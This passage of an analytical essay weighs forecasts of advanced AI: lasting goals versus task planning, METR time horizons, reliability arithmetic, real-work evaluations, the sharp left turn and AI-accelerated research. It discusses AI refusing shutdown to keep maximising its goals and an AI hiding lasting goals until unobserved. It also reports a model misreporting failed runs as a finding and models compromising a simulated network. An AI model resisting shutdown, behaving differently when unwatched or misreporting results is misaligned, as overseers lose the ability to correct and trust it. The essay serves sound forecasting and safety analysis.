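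Ngo's expectation that AI could become superb at mathematics without pursuing goals in the wider world has held up so far. A reader of the 2024 argument about science made a similar point after the November proof, noting that the systems had apparently behaved well and attempted nothing like a takeover. But the proofs are an easy test, because mathematics requires almost no action in the world and a failed idea wastes only computing time. The Riemann proof came as about 17 million lines of code that a computer could check, so nobody had to trust Claude's judgement. An AI that spent years developing a cancer treatment would have to deal with laboratories, budgets and people, and would have many more opportunities to gain power by bad means.

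Yudkowsky took the proof as a serious warning. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he says that the methods behind it should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. He compares it to a company announcing a million tons of uranium at 15% enrichment, which is too weak for a weapon but suggests that the same process could go further. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland also treated the problem as a threshold. In Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*, published before the proof, he says he wouldn't want to meet an AI that could solve it. A week before the announcement, forecasters had expected a proof in about 2035.

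Their surprise is good evidence that AI's mathematical ability grew faster than people expected, but weaker evidence about its power. Yudkowsky's concern about AI research is reasonable because people can test much of that research quickly, but they can't quickly test the long-term strategies that Barak and Edelman discuss.

### Planning for a task and having lasting goals

The fact that Claude planned when given a task doesn't show that it has lasting goals of its own. Carlsmith notes in a footnote to his 2021 report that a system can be an agentic planner when it has a task but have no objectives otherwise. Similarly, a taxi driver can plan a route to the airport for a passenger without having any lasting goal of getting people there.

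In a later essay responding to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Carlsmith considers two ways an AI could acquire ambitious long-term goals, one of which is by accident. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI will probably have a complicated mixture of preferences, and that at least one is likely to be open-ended, so that the AI could always satisfy it a little better with more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that this would make power attractive to the AI without necessarily making it try to take over, because it might also dislike some of the methods required or the consequences of failing. A single ambitious preference would be decisive only if taking over were so easy that the AI would sacrifice almost nothing by doing it.

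Developers could also give an AI long-term goals on purpose, because people want AI that can work towards results several years away. Carlsmith takes this possibility more seriously. But he notes that a business wants an AI that pursues a particular result because somebody has asked for it, and has little reason to want one that cares about the whole future of the universe. Different copies can also receive different requests. For many jobs, such as checking other systems for suspicious behaviour, developers could use AI that cares only about the near future.

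He thinks such an AI should judge each action by whether it follows the instructions, and should not try to maximise the amount of instruction-following over time. An AI that was maximising would have a reason to refuse an instruction to shut down, because it can't follow any instructions once it is off. An AI that only checks whether its present action follows the present instruction would shut down.

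The two kinds of goal become harder to separate as tasks get longer. Suppose a company tells an AI to make as much money as it can over five years without breaking the law. The AI then has many of the same reasons to gain money and influence as an agent that wanted them for itself. Because obeying the law limits how much it can make, a good planner will also tend to find profitable actions that are legal but just as harmful as the illegal ones. Carlsmith accepts that this is a real problem and that at least some AI systems will have to be somewhat ambitious.

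In the 2021 dialogue, Ngo proposed an even more limited planner, which only works out what someone should do in a hypothetical situation. Yudkowsky granted that this might be somewhat safer, but argued that if anyone described the actual world to it as the hypothetical situation, it would produce plans for the actual world without any internal change. He concluded that the danger lies in the planning, whether or not the system cares about reality.

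This is too strong if the danger is that the AI will act against everyone's wishes, because a planner with no lasting goals has no reason to carry out a plan that nobody asked for. But he is right that the ability is the same. An AI that plans only on request can still bring about a wide range of outcomes. The person making the requests chooses which, so much of the power belongs to that person, just as it did to whoever set the goal for the robot that could carry the ball to either end of the valley.

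Researchers could test for lasting goals by giving an AI a hard problem and plenty of computing power, then telling it to stop halfway through while leaving its tools switched on. A system that planned only for the task should do nothing more, while one that had a lasting goal of finding the answer might carry on. The test would work less well on an AI that knew about it, since a good planner with lasting goals could stop and wait until nobody was watching.

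## What does this imply for forecasts of advanced AI?

Forecasters want to know how capable AI systems will become and when, whether or not those systems have lasting goals. What forecasters should measure depends on where those systems' power comes from.

If power comes mainly from planning, forecasters should track how much better a model does on unfamiliar problems when it has longer to think, and its planning horizon, which is how far ahead its predictions still improve its choices. If inherited knowledge matters more, they should track how much practical know-how reaches AI systems and how quickly one copy's discoveries reach the others. If access matters most, they should track how much money firms let AI systems spend, which accounts and machines the systems control, and how many of their decisions a person still has to approve.

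Many forecasts rely on a single measure, the task time horizon, which mixes the effects of how well an agent plans, what it learned in training and which tools it has.

### A week of human work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts that it will succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the method works like this:

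1. Paid professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt the tasks. METR averages the times of those who succeed, and estimates the time for tasks without reliable results.
2. An AI agent with suitable tools attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is where the curve crosses 50%.

Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

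METR's first horizon estimates ranged from two seconds for GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, with the horizon doubling about every seven months. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the estimates using longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold each year, compared with about threefold at the earlier rate.

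Forecasters have tended to expect slower growth. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post from early 2026, reported the tenfold rate but predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 that has not yet appeared. In January, Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, gave a median forecast of a 24-hour time horizon at the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) writes that this forecast already looked too low by March, when METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours.

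The exact horizons are very uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. One reason is that the task set METR (2026) introduced in January had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. ErnestScribbler (2026) finds in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon might really be 17 hours or 92. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, and at the current rate a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress.

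Equal steps on METR's time-horizon chart may not be equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. So even if the time horizon doubles at a steady rate, the underlying ability may not be growing steadily.

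### Long tasks without long foresight

METR's typical long task resembles debugging a complicated program, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each.

A programmer doing this for a week needs a good memory, but they don't need to predict on Monday which fault will appear on Thursday, because they can run the program and see. An agent that predicts only a few steps ahead could therefore finish a very long task if it gets frequent feedback and can correct its course. By contrast, signing a twenty-year lease takes a minute but may require predicting twenty years ahead. Task horizons of a month or more would therefore not rebut the argument that chaos makes long-term strategy unrewarding.

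A better measure of planning would compare the same model with and without time to think. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* provides only the second half of this comparison, putting the model's 50% time horizon without chain of thought (CoT), or written reasoning, at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same group had earlier expected such horizons to pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

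Astra can do much more in a single burst than people expected, but far less than a week's work. The rest of its ability probably comes from writing out ideas, using tools and checking results. The two tests use different tasks, so dividing one horizon by the other would not reliably show how much these steps add.

### A constant chance of failing

An agent that succeeds half the time is not much use for work that has to be right. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposes a simple way to estimate how long a task an agent can complete more reliably. Suppose it has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, measured in human time, and that any failure ruins the task. Its chance of success then halves each time the task gets longer by one 50% horizon:

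chance of success = 0.5^(length of task ÷ 50% horizon)

With a ten-hour horizon, the agent succeeds at 50% of ten-hour tasks, 25% of twenty-hour tasks and 12.5% of thirty-hour tasks. Turning the formula round gives the longest task it can complete at a required success rate:

length of task = 50% horizon × log2(1 ÷ required success rate)

| Required success rate | With a 10-hour horizon | With a 40-hour horizon |
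|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 12.9 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 6.1 hours |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 35 minutes |

Completing a 40-hour task 99% of the time would require a 50% horizon of about 2,760 hours. That is 69 times the current horizon, or about 22 months away if the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months. Forecasts of when AI can do such a task can therefore differ by nearly two years just because one requires a 50% success rate and another requires 99%.

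Ord found that the model fitted METR's 2025 data fairly well. He suggested that long tasks consist of many smaller ones, and that failing any of these means failing the whole task. But agents also fail for reasons other than chance. METR reports that on tasks near GPT-5's 50% horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an independent 50% chance of success on every attempt, it would succeed six times out of six on only one task in 64.

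Some tasks are evidently within an agent's ability and others are not, whatever their length. An agent with a 50% success rate overall may therefore be almost fully reliable for a user who can tell which tasks it can do. Nobody has properly tested the predictions in the 99% column. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

### Repairing mistakes

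In Ord's model every mistake is final, but a careful worker finds most of their mistakes and fixes them. Suppose an agent has a ten-hour horizon, which means that it makes a serious mistake in about 6.7% of hours. Now give it a 50% chance, in each later hour, of finding and repairing the mistake. After a while, the share of the time that its work contains an unrepaired mistake settles at:

0.067 ÷ (0.067 + 0.5) = 12%

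With repairs, the agent would succeed about 88% of the time, whether the task took 100 hours or 1,000. Without them, it would complete only about one in a thousand 100-hour tasks, even though it would make the same number of mistakes and see equally far ahead either way.

Some mistakes can't be repaired, such as deleting the only copy of a file or spending the whole budget. If one mistake in a hundred is of this kind, the chance of success starts to fall again, but it takes about 1,000 hours to halve. Ord noticed that people's success rates in METR's data seemed to fall more slowly with task length than the model predicts, possibly because people are better at recovering from mistakes.

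An AI that became somewhat better at checking its own work could gain a much longer time horizon quite suddenly. On METR's chart, this would look the same as a sudden improvement in planning. To tell them apart, forecasters would need the success rate at each task length. If that rate levels off on long tasks instead of continuing to fall, the longer horizon probably comes from the AI correcting its own mistakes.

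### Real research and office work

Companies have begun to measure how agents perform on the companies' own work, which is messier than METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents, working without help, completed 46% of the research tasks from staff that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that success depended heavily on the kind of work. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of the time when writing code to run finished models.

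By Ord's formula, success at 46% of three-hour tasks implies a horizon of about 2.7 hours, up from 1.4 hours in March. The horizon nearly doubled in seven months, but at METR's rate of growth it would have nearly quadrupled. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's staff chose which tasks to hand over. They may have avoided tasks they expected the agents to fail, which would make the agents look better. They may also have handed over harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress.

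*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such company data with extrapolations of METR's horizons for similar models. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. Naam concludes that the charts greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research.

The data support that conclusion, although METR warns against reading its horizons this way. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. METR also times people who are new to the project. A task that takes a newcomer a week may take an employee a day or two, so part of the gap comes from how each organisation counts hours.

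In October, the research group Epoch AI tested whether six models could do its staff's work by giving them 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). People graded the results by the standards they would apply to an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

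One of Astra's failures shows why noticing mistakes matters. Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do. A careful researcher would have become suspicious and rerun the experiment, whereas planning further ahead would not have helped much.

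*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) again found that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two are roughly equal on an index that combines many benchmarks. The models tended to stick with their first attempt and to prefer their own output to better human work, which would make it hard for them to find their mistakes.

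METR's new tests of judgement had similar results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new evaluations of AI, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of programs because a computer can check each one, but they have no such check for whether a research question is good.

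AI agents still succeed at few paid freelance projects, but their success rate is rising fast. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. The best agent matched or beat the professional in 2.5% of projects when the index first appeared, and Claude Fable 5 later did so in 15.8%. The newer agents also had better supporting software, so the models account for only part of the increase.

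### A network and some small shops

Agents do best when the goal is clear and nobody opposes them. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, without human help. The models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, so a skilled attack is cheap under these conditions, but the result doesn't show how the models would do against defenders who noticed and responded.

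Running a business tests whether an agent can stay on course for months. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gave language models a simulated vending machine. The agents had to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. The best models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong. An agent might assume a delivery had arrived when it hadn't, fail to sell anything, and then become fixated on an irrelevant problem. These failures had no clear connection with the agent's memory filling up. The agents mostly lacked a way to recover from small mistakes.

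Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a real shop in Anthropic's office in 2025. The shop lost money at first. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost and didn't take up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost about $15. The shop did much better later that year, after the companies gave it newer models, better tools for tracking costs and customers, and procedures such as checking prices and delivery times before making an offer.

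The shop's results could be credited to better planning by the newer models or to knowledge inherited through the procedures, which human shopkeepers worked out long ago. The companies changed both, so the results don't show which explanation is right. All these business results also come from models that are now at least about a year old. Progress on long games has since been fast. According to Mantell and Stewart, in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Unlike a business, though, a game has fixed rules and lets a player who loses start again.

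### Will there be a sudden jump?

If humans are powerful because they crossed some threshold in general intelligence, AI might cross it too, and gain power quickly. Soares made this forecast in 2022 and called the event a "sharp left turn". He expects that some team's AI will eventually generalise well enough to master fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology. It could then reshape the world as humans do and chimpanzees do not. It would probably not need training in each skill, just as humans reached the Moon without evolving to build rockets.

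Soares does not assume that the AI improves itself first. His evidence is that natural selection produced one species that quickly surpassed all the others, by using machines, in measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo weight. He also expects the AI's good behaviour to fail at the same time, because training pulls an AI towards accurate thinking much more strongly than towards the goals people want it to have.

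Soares mentions the objection that the decisive change was the invention of culture, but declines to argue about it. The objection deserves an answer because the timing supports it. For nearly all of the time that people have had modern brains, they could not fly. Their airspeed rose sharply only after they had accumulated enough knowledge to build balloons and aeroplanes. This weakens the idea that crossing a threshold in intelligence is enough to cause a jump in capability. AI might still make such a jump, because it already has that knowledge and can share new discoveries quickly.

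The forecast is also hard to test in advance. Soares admits that people who doubt it now will probably go on doubting it until it is too late, because most of the early evidence he expects is already available. He says he might change his mind if AI passed certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn, but he doesn't specify the thresholds.

Another route to rapid change is AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examined whether this was already happening. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI is probably responsible for most of the increase. Outsiders can't check much of this because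 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI must be helping researchers to produce this result:

1. Models improve because developers use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, doubling overall progress means finding better methods about two to three times as fast.
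2. Finding methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up, or about four to nine times.
3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Keeping up the faster pace therefore takes still more labour, perhaps ten times the original amount.

Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12. Cotra says that if better models speed up research further, and that research produces better models, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

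The same arithmetic is also a reason for caution, because if experiments are scarce, doubling the speed of methods again takes another fourfold increase in effective labour. An AI could supply that labour by thinking faster, but it couldn't finish an experiment that needs a month of computing in a day. Mowshowitz notes that METR had seen no such bottleneck so far. Forecasters who think access matters most should still watch how much computing power companies set aside for experiments, since researchers have to share it however good their AI is.

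### Dates for different events

People who expect gradual change usually accept that AI will become very capable, but they think its effects depend on how quickly firms and governments adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue this in *AI as Normal Technology*. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor was not surprised by METR's tests of judgement and told MIT Technology Review that much more work of this kind was needed.

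Patel shortened his timelines in November 2026, largely because of AI's results in mathematics. He had previously expected superintelligence to take most of a decade or longer. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Two weeks later, in a debate Patel hosted, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that a rapid feedback loop in AI research would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for automating all work was 2040.

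These forecasts conflict less than their dates suggest. AI could match the best experts in 2030 and still take another ten years to replace all drivers, nurses and roofers, because that would also require robots, factories and permission. A forecaster who thinks planning is sufficient for power should expect a shorter delay, since a good enough planner would find ways around these obstacles. A forecaster who thinks access matters most should expect a long delay, even if AI reaches expert level as early as Patel predicts.

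### Results that would separate the views

The time horizon alone will not settle this disagreement, because all three views can explain why it is growing. They make different predictions about what happens when somebody changes one thing and leaves the rest alone:

| Change | If planning matters most | If inherited knowledge matters most | If access matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model gets ten times longer to think about an unfamiliar job | Large improvement | Little improvement without good notes | Improvement stops when the budget or permissions run out |
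| An older model gets a newer one's notes and procedures | It stays well behind | It nearly catches up | Little changes for either |
| A simulated business starts with $50 instead of $5,000 | Better planners make up most of the difference | Agents with proven methods make up most of it | Most agents stay far behind |
| Firms let existing models spend more and act without approval | Small effect | Small effect | Large effect, without any new model |

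Andon Labs or a similar group could run the first three tests today. The $50 business test would be especially useful, because it makes a good planner start from a weak position. A fair version would include rivals who respond and customers who can refuse to buy.

Another test is how quickly models improve at work that is hard to check, such as judging philosophical arguments or choosing research questions. If they improve at it as fast as they improve at programming, without special training, that would support Yudkowsky's view that hard problems mostly need the same skill. If they lag at it for several more years while improving quickly at programming, that would suggest that AI gets good mainly at what it can practise.

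A sudden jump and a gradual change would also look different in the Remote Labor Index. On Soares's view, success rates in architecture, animation and data analysis should at some point rise sharply at about the same time, including in fields where developers had done little training. If AI improves field by field, the rates should rise at different times, mostly where developers have collected examples and built tools. Either way, forecasters who expect slow adoption should predict that many clients will keep paying people for a while after the AI's work is good enough.
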